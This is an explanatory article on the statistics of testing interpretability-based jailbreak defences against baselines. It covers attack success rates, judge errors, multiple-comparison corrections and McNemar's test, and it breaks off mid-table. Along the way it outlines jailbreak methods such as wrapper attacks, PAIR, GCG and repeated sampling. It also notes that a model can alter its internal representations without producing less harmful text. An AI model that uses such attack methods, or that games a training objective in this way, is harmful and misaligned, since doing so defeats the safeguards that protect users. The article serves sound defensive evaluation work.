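# Testing whether an interpretability-based defence beats several baselines: significance levels, reduction targets and multiple comparisons

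## What is being compared, and the statistics needed to follow it

An interpretability-based defence modifies a language model, guided by an analysis of its internal workings, and is intended to make attacks on the model fail more often. The attacks are mostly jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. A paper that proposes such a defence usually includes a table in which the new method has a lower attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds, than several existing defences. Whether the table supports the claim that the new defence beats the others depends on the number of comparisons it contains as well as the size of the differences in ASR.

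### From an analysis to a defence

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token (a word or a piece of one) has an activation, which is a list of often thousands of numbers that the next layer processes. Interpretability researchers look for structure in these lists. The simplest kind is a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that appears more strongly when the model behaves in a certain way.

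In *The Assistant Axis*, for example, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play up to 275 characters, such as an editor or a jester, and averaged the activations for each. They then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the model's average activation when it behaves as its normal assistant self. The resulting vector points from playing someone else to being the assistant. Steering means adding a multiple of such a vector to the activations while the model writes. When Lu and colleagues steered the models slightly away from the assistant end, they took on other personas more readily, a tendency that persona-based jailbreaks exploit. To counter this, the researchers capped the activations, clamping them only when they fell outside a normal range along the axis. Harmful responses fell, and the models' capabilities did not suffer.

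A single direction can be imprecise, since many concepts may share the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to represent an activation using a few active features out of many thousands, and then to rebuild the activation from them. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes CC-Delta, a defence built on SAEs, the smallest of which has about 65,000 features. CC-Delta looks for features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request. While the model runs, it shifts those features back towards their values for the bare request, which the model has learned to refuse. It then decodes the result into an ordinary activation and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) used a cruder method,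 inserting pretrained SAEs into the model as it ran. Jailbreaks succeeded up to five times less often than on the undefended model.

Other defences retrain the model. Circuit Breakers, a 2024 method, does this by changing the model's internal representations, and *Training with Honeypots* (2026) sets out the method's two-part objective. For harmful responses, training penalises any positive cosine similarity (a measure of how far two vectors point the same way) between the new model's representations and the original's. For benign responses, it penalises the squared distance between them, to preserve ordinary behaviour. *Training with Honeypots* also warns that a model can learn to change its representations of harmful responses without becoming much less likely to produce the harmful text. A change in the representations is therefore weak evidence that the defence works, and the defence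 has to be tested on the model's outputs.

### Attacks, judges and baselines

An attack type is a method for turning any harmful request into a prompt. Assogba and colleagues distinguish wrapper attacks, which put the original request inside a template, from re-writer attacks, which paraphrase or replace its wording. They also ran PAIR, in which a second language model refines the prompt over up to twenty turns based on the target's replies. Papers test several attack types because a defence can stop one and be nearly useless against another.

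When there are thousands of replies, a judge (a language model with grading instructions) usually then decides whether each one really contains what the attacker wanted. Assogba and colleagues averaged the scores of two judges, a general model working from a rubric and a small model fine-tuned to match the rubric-based scores. Judges make errors, and these can be biased in one direction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that tests run directly on raw judge scores give too many false positives, even where the judge agrees closely with human graders.

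A defence can also easily achieve a low ASR by breaking the model, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Papers therefore add other metrics, such as how often the model refuses harmless requests or how fluent its replies remain.

A defence's apparent advantage depends on which baseline it is compared with, so a test needs several. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that scales the model's own layer-by-layer updates according to how diffuse its attention has become, and compares it with seven other defences and with no defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over seven attack types, TERM stops 97.00% of attacks, while the other defences stop between 55.00% and 91.86%. TERM's lead is therefore 42 percentage points over the weakest of them but only about 5 over the strongest. An average can also hide attack types on which a defence does worse. On the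 same model, under a role-play template called AIM, TERM stopped 89% of attacks and the strongest baseline stopped all of them.

Baselines can also help isolate a cause. Assogba and colleagues included a steering method that makes the same kind of shift directly in the activations, without an SAE, which helps show whether the SAE adds anything. They also included a prompt that reminds the model to behave safely and, as reference points, two retraining methods (Circuit Breakers and latent adversarial training), although these had seen more training data. The fivefold figure from Saiyed and colleagues comes from a comparison with an undefended model, which is a much easier test than any of these.

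### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. A research group compares its SAE-based defence, D, with four baselines, B1 to B4. It runs six attack types on the same 200 harmful requests. For every reply, it records three metrics: whether the attack succeeded, a harmfulness grade from 0 to 1, and a fluency grade. We assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes.

Under one of the six attacks, B1 fails on 40 requests, an ASR of 20%, and D fails on 24, an ASR of 12%. ("Fails" means that the attack got through.) The absolute reduction is 8 percentage points and the relative reduction is 8/20, or 40%. Since both defences faced the same requests, the outcomes can be paired:

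| | D fails | D holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B1 fails** | 13 | 27 | 40 |
| **B1 holds** | 11 | 149 | 160 |
| **Total** | 24 | 176 | 200 |

Is D better than B1 under this attack, or did it have a lucky set of requests?

### One test

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the data may lead us to reject. Here the null hypothesis is that D and B1 have the same true ASR under this attack. The two defences had the same outcome on 162 of the 200 requests, which gives no reason to prefer either. The other 38 split 27 to 11 in D's favour. If the null hypothesis were true, each of the 38 would be equally likely to favour D or B1, and a split at least as uneven as 27 to 11, in either direction, would occur in about 1.4% of repetitions.

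That figure, 0.014, is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people very often read it that way. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis and everything else in the model of the data. One of those other assumptions is that nobody chose to report this result because its p-value was small. A p-value of 0.014 might mean that D is better, or that the group ran many tests and is showing the best one.

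The significance level, alpha, is the p-value at or below which the group will reject the null hypothesis. The group has to fix it before seeing the data. The usual choice is 0.05, so the group would reject with a p-value of 0.014. A false positive (a Type I error) is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is true. At an alpha of 0.05, a test of a true null hypothesis has at most a 1 in 20 chance of producing a false positive. The share of published rejections that are wrong can differ from 1 in 20, because it also depends on how many of the tested differences were real.

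The opposite mistake is a false negative, in which the test misses a real difference. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size. A study with 80% power against an 8-point difference will miss a difference of that size one time in five. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two independent studies of the same real effect each have 80% power, both will reach significance only 64% of the time. In 32% of cases only one will, and readers will probably think the studies conflict.

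A large p-value also doesn't show that two defences are equal. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials, each with an observed difference of 3. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is 2 in the first trial, which gives p = 0.13, and 1 in the second, which gives p = 0.003. The estimated effect is the same in both trials, and the p-values differ only because the second estimate is more precise.

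An approximate 95% confidence interval for the absolute reduction, comparing D with B1, runs from about 2 to 14 points. These are roughly the true differences that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. If the group repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true difference, provided the assumptions hold. So D is probably better than B1 under this attack, but the data fit a negligible improvement nearly as well as a very large one.

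### Seventy-two tests

With four baselines, six attack types and three metrics, the group has 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 possible comparisons that involve D. Comparing the baselines with one another would add more. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that K models give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so five defences give 10, of which the claim about D needs only 4. Real papers go well past 72 comparisons. The main comparison by Dang and colleagues sets TERM against eight alternatives (including no defence) on seven attacks and two tests of over-refusal, for three models, which gives 216 possible comparisons.

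Suppose D is no different from the baselines in any of the 72 tests. Each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive, so we expect 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 false positives. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) does the same calculation for 60 tests and gets 3. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁷², or about 97.5%.

Some of these false positives would go against D, and nobody would present those as wins for it. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), therefore counts only errors in the new treatment's favour, which are half of the total in an ordinary two-sided test. Counted this way, the chance of at least one such error is about 5% for two independent tests, 7% for three and 22% for ten. For 72 it is still about 84%.

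A set of tests is called a family, and the probability of at least one false rejection in it is the family-wise error rate (FWER). Even with only four independent tests, each at the 5% level, the FWER is 19% if all the null hypotheses are true (Wason, Stecher and Mander, 2014, *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials*). D is also compared with four baselines under a single attack on a single metric.

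The oldest correction is the Bonferroni rule, which keeps the FWER at or below alpha over m hypotheses by testing each one at alpha/m. With alpha = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0125 for four tests and about 0.0007 for 72. The rule works because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. At most m of the null hypotheses are true, and each true one has at most an alpha/m chance of being falsely rejected, so the chance of any false rejection is at most m × alpha/m = alpha. This proof doesn't assume that the tests are independent or that anyone knows which null hypotheses are true.

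The stricter threshold reduces power. With 38 disagreements between D and B1, a split of 26 to 12 is enough to reject at 0.05. Rejecting at 0.0007 takes a split of at least 30 to 8, so the observed 27 to 11 is well short of significance. Methods such as Holm's procedure and Dunnett's test recover some of the lost power. The size of the correction also depends heavily on whether all 72 tests belong in one family.

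Another approach allows some false rejections but limits their expected share of all rejections, called the false discovery rate (FDR). The share counts as zero when nothing is rejected. If a procedure holds the FDR at 10% and rejects 30 of the 72 hypotheses, typically about three of those 30 rejections would be false, though nobody could say which. FDR control is a weaker guarantee than FWER control. As Wason and colleagues point out, any procedure that controls the FWER at some level also controls the FDR at that level.

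The 97.5% figure assumed independence, but the 72 tests are far from independent because D takes part in all of them. If the SAE features suit these particular 200 requests, D will look good against B1, B2, B3 and B4. If the noise in each of the five defences' results is independent and equal in size, half of the noise in each comparison comes from D, and D's comparisons with any two baselines have a correlation of 0.5. The same requests are also used in all six attacks, and a request that is easy to exploit under one attack may well be easy under another. The three metrics are also based on the same replies, so an outright refusal will score as both a failed attack and harmless.

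When several drugs in a medical trial share one control group, this kind of overlap lowers the FWER but makes further errors more likely once there has been one (Molloy, White and colleagues, 2022, *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*). If all 72 tests were copies of a single test, the chance of any false positive would be 5%, and in that 5% of studies all 72 results would be false positives. The real chance for this group of tests lies somewhere between 5% and 97.5%, and finding it would take a simulation or resampling the data. The expected number of false positives stays at 3.6 however strongly the tests are correlated, but stronger correlation concentrates them in fewer studies. So a table in which D beats all four baselines under the same attack is weaker evidence than four independent wins would be.

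## Stating the claim: which quantity, against which baselines

The p-value of 0.014 for D against B1 is useful only if the 20% and the 12% behind it measure the same thing. Published attack success rates often don't, because researchers use that term for several different quantities. The phrase "beats the baselines" is also ambiguous, with at least five possible meanings, some much easier to support than others.

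### What an attack success rate estimates

An ASR of 12% on 200 requests is an estimate. A defence has to work on more than the requests tested, so the claim that D is safer than B1 is about a wider population of requests, of which the 200 are a sample. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the quantity being estimated is a probability. To define it, researchers have to specify which replies count as harmful, which population of requests they mean, and the conditions of the attack, such as how many attempts the attacker gets.

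Two ASRs are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if the ASRs measure those probabilities accurately, which they call measurement validity. They liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a flaw that adding patients would not fix.

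Attack success rates (ASRs) often fail the coherence condition because they are based on different numbers of attempts per request. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 chat model, against 31% for GCG, an older attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. For GCG, they generated one reply per request. For their own attack, they generated eight replies at each of 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words, and a scoring model picked the most harmful of the 392 replies. In effect, the 31% is the chance that a single reply is harmful, and the 89% is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 is.

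If each reply to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. The attack success rate (ASR) for the same model and prompt is therefore 1% if researchers score a single reply, or 98% if they count any harmful reply among 392 as a success. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies at each setting, the one-reply ASR stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. The best-of-49 ASR rose with randomness, because the chance of success on many requests rose from almost zero to a small value.

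Chouldechova and colleagues also tried the simplest possible attack, sending the harmful request unaltered again and again. Chu and colleagues (2024) had compared 17 jailbreak methods, counting a success if any of about 50 attempts worked. On Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models they tested, the best method reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. The unaltered request, sent once, had a 31% success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent it 50 times, with the model's sampling set to be very random, and reached 83%. They used a different judge, so their 83% is not strictly comparable with Chu and colleagues' figures, but repetition clearly accounted for much of the rise from 31%.

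The same problem arises with defences. Suppose that under defence X an attack always works on 20% of requests and never on the rest, while under defence Y each attempt at any request has a 20% chance of working. Both have a one-attempt ASR of 20%, but over 50 attempts X's ASR is still 20% and Y's is almost 100%. A defence that makes a model's replies less predictable could shift results from the first pattern to the second without changing the one-attempt ASR.

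The other attack conditions need to match too. An attacker can build prompts against the defended model itself (a direct attack) or reuse prompts built against another model (a transfer attack). If B1 faced direct attacks and D faced transfer attacks, their ASRs estimate different quantities.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the choice of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for the category of political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt and clearly not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. A defence that refuses prompts like these lowers its ASR without making anyone safer.

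In the running example, a usable definition of D's ASR would be the probability that a single attempt with this attack gets a harmful reply from D. The attack must be built against D itself, the request must be drawn from the same source as the 200, and harm must be judged by a written standard. B1's ASR needs the same definition with B1 in place of D.

### Errors by the judge

The running example has so far had a perfect judge. A real judge misses some successful attacks and flags some failed ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successful. If the true attack success rate is *a*, the ASR that researchers should expect to observe is

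E(ASR) = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to two systems that each have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each system, but its mix of errors differs. For the first system, its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, which gives an expected ASR of 0.46. For the second, its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30, which gives an expected ASR of 0.60. The first system looks 14 points safer only because of the judge's errors. Reporting the judge's accuracy for each system would not reveal the problem.

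A significance test can't correct this bias. A p-value accounts for random variation in the sampled requests and replies, but its calculation assumes that the ASRs measure the right thing. More data would reduce the random error but not the bias, so a larger study would be more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. With 200 independent requests for each of these two systems, an ordinary test at the 0.05 level would find a significant difference about 81% of the time, and with 1,000 it would do so almost every time.

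Confidence intervals have the same weakness. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports 90% intervals computed from raw judge verdicts over 1,000 random splits of a dataset. For some combinations of judge and model, none of the intervals contained the true value.

If the judge has the same error rates on both defences' replies, its errors distort the comparison less. The expected difference in ASR is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. Two equally good defences still get equal expected ASRs, so the test remains valid but loses power. The errors also shrink the estimated reduction. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, true rates of 20% and 12% become expected ASRs of 22% and 15.2%, and a relative reduction of 40% shrinks to 31%.

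False positives matter most when the true success rate is low, as it will be under any decent defence. D's 12% and B1's 20% could both come from a true rate of 15% if the judge caught 80% of real successes under both defences, but flagged 9.4% of B1's harmless replies and none of D's. Many attempts per request make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, it will find a "success" in 98% of requests after 392 attempts at each, even if the model never wrote anything harmful.

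There is good evidence that judges treat systems differently. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two popular judges on more than five million replies. The gap between the two judges' ASRs varied by up to 24 points across models and 25 across attacks, so at least one judge's errors must have depended on the model or attack. They also cite Hughes and colleagues (2024), who found that judges wrongly flag more replies from models trained with Circuit Breakers than from other models. Circuit Breakers is a common baseline for interpretability-based defences, and a paper that relies on raw verdicts will tend to make it look worse than it is.

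In another case, the result depended on the judge. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. According to the automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of the attacks and Claude 78.9% (p ≈ 0.004). According to human judges on the same benchmark, the figures were 92% and 90% (p ≈ 0.38).

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results for judges, based on 6,642 human-labelled replies. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless replies, one standard judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals that make up most replies to attacks. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to the doubtful cases, and the data can't show how many successful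 attacks the filtering judge missed. The variation between models and attacks is still informative, since all the replies went through the same filter.

Researchers can correct for judge errors if they know how large they are. Solving the formula for *a* gives

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a set of human-labelled replies, and widening the confidence interval to account for uncertainty in both that set and the test set. The correction gives 0.5 for both of the equally safe systems when it uses the judge's error rates for each system separately.

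Measuring the error rates on one system and using them for the other saves labour but can bias the comparison. In that example, using the first system's rates for both would put the second at (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this happens in general, because the correction divides any mismatch by TPR − FPR. In one of Fiedler's cases, on biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another. Raw verdicts from one judge put the better model 12.7 points behind, and correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake but left an interval more than 110 points wide, because the judge could hardly tell right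 from wrong answers for one of the models. The same algebra applies to jailbreaks, although this case used exam questions.

So a comparison of D with four baselines needs human labels for replies from all five, including replies that the judge marked as safe. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defence. That would reveal an error like the 9.4% above, as about eight false flags for B1 and none for D, but it would not settle a difference of two or three points. If the judge turns out to be poor, Fiedler also recommends making a weaker claim rather than picking whichever correction gives the most favourable answer.

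### Five meanings of "beats the baselines"

Suppose all the ASRs are comparable. The group's claim about D and its four baselines could be any of the following. Each null hypothesis is about true ASRs, and "no better" means an ASR at least as high.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| D beats at least one baseline | D is no better than any of the four | One p-value below a corrected threshold |
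| D beats B1, and separately B2, and so on | Four null hypotheses, each that D is no better than one named baseline | A corrected test for each |
| D beats all four | D is no better than at least one of them | All four p-values at or below alpha |
| D beats the best baseline | D is no better than the baseline with the lowest ASR | The same as for beating all four |
| D beats the average baseline | D's ASR is at least the mean of the four | One test of D against the mean |

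A paper that highlights whichever comparison came out significant supports only the very weak claim that the defence beats at least one baseline. Each extra baseline gives another chance to find a significant result, so this claim needs a correction for multiple comparisons, such as the Bonferroni rule.

Separate claims about named baselines help a reader who already runs B2 decide whether to switch. They also allow a mixed result, such as a win over B1 and B2 and inconclusive results against the others. Because each claim could be false independently of the others, the group has to control the error rate across all four claims.

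The average is the easiest of the five to misuse. If the baselines have ASRs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, a new defence at 15% is ten points better than the average but worse than the best baseline. Adding a weak baseline raises the average and makes it easier to beat. Comparing a defence with the average takes only one test and needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but few readers want to know whether it beats the average.

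Beating the best baseline is the same as beating all of them, since D's ASR is below the lowest of the four exactly when it is below every one. But nobody knows which baseline is truly the best. If the group tests D only against the baseline with the lowest observed ASR, it might pick the wrong one. Chance has probably lowered that baseline's observed ASR somewhat, which makes it harder for D to beat and so reduces the danger. However, in paired data a p-value also depends on how often two defences disagree, so the baseline with the lowest ASR need not be the one with the largest p-value. Testing D against all four avoids the problem. If the group instead names the best baseline beforehand, from earlier studies, it needs only one test, but its claim is then about that baseline only.

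### Testing "better than all"

Most researchers who introduce a defence want to say that it is better than everything they compared it with. They can test this by comparing D with each baseline at level alpha and making the claim only if every comparison is significant. If the p-values are two-sided, each difference must also be in D's favour. This procedure needs no correction for multiple comparisons, however many baselines there are.

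If the null hypothesis is true, D fails to beat at least one baseline, say B3. The group then makes the false claim only if the test against B3 rejects a true null hypothesis, which happens with probability at most alpha. Requiring the three other tests to succeed as well can't raise that probability.

The tests don't have to be independent, which matters because D takes part in all of them. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test, because the null hypothesis is a union (D fails to beat B1, or B2, or B3, or B4) and the claim is an intersection (D beats B1 and B2 and B3 and B4). *Familial inference* (2022) credits it to a 1982 article by Roger Berger and contrasts it with Roy's older union-intersection test, which suits a claim about "at least one". Berger's 1980 technical report, *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, had already given the proof,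 with the example of upholstery fabric that has to meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. A buyer who tests every property at 5% has at most a 5% chance of accepting a fabric that falls short on any of them.

The chance of a false claim is often far below alpha. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the example of two independent tests with true null hypotheses, where the chance of rejecting both is alpha squared, or 0.25% at the usual alpha of 5%. With four such tests, it would be about six in a million. This can look wasteful, and someone might propose a looser threshold such as 0.47, at which four independent tests would all succeed by chance only about 5% of the time.

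That proposal fails when D ties with one baseline and easily beats the other three. Three of the tests are then certain to succeed, so the chance of a false claim is the fourth test's error rate, which is now 47%. Anyone could make a defence more likely to pass by adding three weak baselines to one strong one. Berger proves that this is the worst case and that, under mild conditions, the error rate reaches alpha when each test is run at alpha, so the threshold can't be any looser. The FDA takes the same position on drugs that have to succeed on two outcomes, and rejects suggestions to test each at 0.06 or 0.07 to make up for lost power.

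Requiring every test to succeed reduces power substantially. If D is truly better than all four baselines, and each of four independent tests has 80% power, all four succeed only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. With the seven rival defences that Dang and colleagues used for TERM, the figure would be 21%. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, deal with the same problem at Spotify, where a product change must not harm any of several "guardrail" measures. They apply a Bonferroni correction to misses instead of false positives. A joint power of 80% allows a 20% chance of missing at least one real difference. Splitting that equally among four tests gives each a 5% chance of a miss, so each needs 95% power. This guarantees at least 80% joint power however the tests depend on each other. If they are independent, 94.6% power per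 test is enough.

Positive correlation between the tests raises their joint power, because they then tend to succeed together. A shared D can produce a correlation of 0.5, at which four tests with 80% power each would all succeed about 56% of the time. At that correlation, each test would need about 93% power for the joint power to reach 80%. If the four tests were perfectly correlated and each had 80% power, their joint power would also be 80%.

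Correlation can't raise the joint power above that of the least powerful test, though, and in practice the tests are rarely equally powerful. A study that could detect TERM's 5-point lead over its strongest rival would almost always detect its 42-point lead over the weakest, so the power to claim "better than all" is close to the power to show that TERM beats the strongest baseline. That comparison should determine the number of requests.

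The rule also applies to claims that combine metrics. The comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet came with a claim that o1 was better in two respects, resisting more attacks and refusing fewer harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues read the counts off a published chart and got p-values of about 0.004 for attacks and 0.12 for harmless requests. Only one of the two passes, so those public datasets do not support the combined claim even with the automated judge's verdicts taken at face value. (Larger internal datasets did support it, according to Beyer and colleagues.)

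In the running example, the claim that D beats all four baselines requires four significant p-values, and the 0.014 against B1 is one of them. If another were 0.20, the claim would fail. The group could not then use the same uncorrected p-values to claim that D beats the other three, because those would be separate claims chosen after seeing the results, which the proof above does not cover.

### Fair baselines

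A test compares the defences as the researchers ran them. If they spent a month tuning D and ran B1 with its default settings, a small p-value shows that a tuned D beats an untuned B1. Most interpretability-based defences have settings that matter a lot, such as the layer at which to intervene and how strongly to steer, and so do the baselines. Tuning them with equal effort means trying a similar number of settings for each defence, with the same computing budget, on requests that are not part of the final test.

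Copying a baseline's ASR from its original paper is risky even when the model and the attack have the same names. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable variations in prompt formatting, character filtering and numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and leaving out the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) lowered it to 47%. D's 8-point lead over B1 is smaller than the spread from these details alone, so the group has to run every baseline itself, in the same setup as D.

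Training data can favour either side. In the comparison by Assogba and colleagues, the retrained baselines had more of it than CC-Delta. The data can also overlap with the test. Many attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here", and a defence trained to resist that phrase will look strong against all of them. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model trained against GCG, which held up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same phrases but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which doesn't depend on them. If D's features came from examples of the six attacks in the test, and B1's designers had never seen those attacks, D's advantage may not extend to a seventh attack.

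A fair comparison also requires the defences to reduce usefulness by similar amounts. B1, with an ASR of 20%, could match D's 12% by refusing 40% of all requests at random, since 60% of 20% is 12%. Beyer and colleagues found that few papers on defences report refusals of harmless requests alongside safety. To compare defences fairly, the group can adjust each one until it refuses the same share of harmless requests, say 5%, and then compare ASRs. If a defence has no such setting, the group can report both rates and claim an improvement only if D is better on one and no worse on the other. Showing that D is no worse requires a separate test.

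Dropping a strong baseline changes the claim. "Better than all" covers only the baselines in the test, so without B3 the null hypothesis is about B1, B2 and B4, and a significant result doesn't show whether D beats B3. The new claim is also easier to support, because the strongest baseline usually decides the outcome. Leaving out TERM's strongest rival, for example, could only have widened TERM's lead without making TERM any better.

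There may be good reasons to leave a baseline out, for instance if it requires retraining the whole model while D only adjusts a model as it runs. The group should decide on the omission before seeing any results and narrow the claim to match, for example to "better than the four other defences that need no retraining". A test that omits the best existing defence can't support a general claim to beat existing defences.

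## Testing one comparison: paired outcomes and the unit of analysis

Once the group has run D and B1 in the same setup and checked the judge, it has to decide whether the difference between 24 and 40 successful attacks could be due to chance. The choice of test depends on how the group collected the data, and here the data are paired by request.

### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs, the requests where one defence failed and the other held, and it is the source of the 0.014 for the 27 to 11 split between D and B1. Under the null hypothesis, the 11 behaves like the number of heads in 38 tosses of a fair coin, so the exact two-sided p-value is

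p = 2 × [C(38, 0) + C(38, 1) + … + C(38, 11)] / 2³⁸ = 0.0139,

where C(38, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 38. The sum gives the chance of 11 heads or fewer, and doubling it allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether compressing a language model has damaged it, and shows that discarding the items on which two models agree leaves the statistical signal unchanged. Those items still affect the size of the difference. If one defence alone succeeds on 27 requests and the other alone succeeds on 11, the gap is 8 percentage points on a set of 200 requests but 0.8 points on a set of 2,000. The p-value is the same in both cases, so a paper should report the gap as well.

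The exact test is conservative because the count can only take whole values. With 38 discordant pairs, a 26 to 12 split has a p-value of 0.034 and a 25 to 13 split has a p-value of 0.073, so a test at the 0.05 level has an actual false positive rate of 0.034. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the exact test's rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. They prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. Its rate averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario, although there is no proof that it always will. McNemar's original version replaces the coin-toss distribution with a normal curve. For a 27 to 11 split, it gives z = (27 − 11)/√38 = 2.60. Its false positive rate exceeded 5%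 in 29% of the scenarios but never exceeded 5.4%.

For D against B1, the mid-p value is 0.0095 and the normal-curve value is 0.0094. A continuity-corrected form of the normal-curve test gives 0.015. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the corrected form, but some software still uses it. For example, the Python library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) switches to it once there are 25 discordant pairs.

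All these p-values are below 0.05. However, the Bonferroni threshold for four baselines is 0.0125, and the mid-p value is below it while the exact value of 0.014 is above it. The group therefore has to choose its version of the test before it sees the data. The running example uses the exact value.

### What pairing gains

An ordinary test of two proportions ignores the pairing. It pools the two ASRs into a single rate of 16%, which gives the difference a standard error of √(0.16 × 0.84 × 2/200), or 3.7 points. The 8-point gap is then 2.18 standard errors, and p = 0.029. This calculation would be right if D and B1 had faced separate sets of 200 requests. The test would then have to allow for the chance that B1 got the harder set, which cannot happen when both defences face the same requests.

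The gain comes from the covariance between the two defences' outcomes:

Var(difference) = Var(B1) + Var(D) − 2 × Cov(B1, D).

Both defences fail on 13 of the 200 requests, compared with about 5 (20% × 12% × 200) if their outcomes were independent. This correlation of about 0.32 reduces the standard error of the difference to 3.0 points, from 3.6 for separate sets of requests. The 3.7 above is slightly larger because it assumes equal ASRs. To match the paired precision with separate sets, the group would need about 290 requests for each defence.

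Pairing helps more when the two systems are more similar. Kübler and colleagues describe a model and its compressed copy that are both right about half the time and disagree on 10% of items. Treating their scores as independent overstates the standard error by a factor of 2.2, compared with 1.2 for D and B1. Comparing a model with and without steering is probably closer to the compression case, since the weights are the same. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired test and by 8 points in a paired one.

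A paired test needs the outcome for every request, and many papers publish only totals. Totals of 40 and 24 are compatible with any discordant split from 16–0, if B1 failed wherever D did, to 40–24, if they never failed together. The exact p-value is 0.00003 for the first split and about 0.06 for the second. A reader who has only the two ASRs can run the unpaired test but not the paired one. Publishing the four cells of the two-by-two table would let readers run both.

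### Intervals for a single ASR

Readers also want to know how precise each ASR is. The textbook 95% interval for an observed rate p̂ on n requests is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. The approximation is poor near 0% and 100%, because the distribution of the observed rate is lopsided there. The formula also estimates the margin of error from the observed rate, p̂, so the margin is zero when no attacks succeed.

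The Wilson interval avoids this by using the margin that each candidate value would imply. It contains every true rate θ that satisfies

|p̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

Solving for θ means solving a quadratic equation, whose two roots are the ends of the interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval replaces the normal curve with exact binomial probabilities. It contains every θ for which the probability of a result at least as high as the one observed is 2.5% or more, and so is the probability of a result at least as low. This guarantees at least 95% coverage, but the interval is usually wider.

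| Successful attacks out of 200 | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
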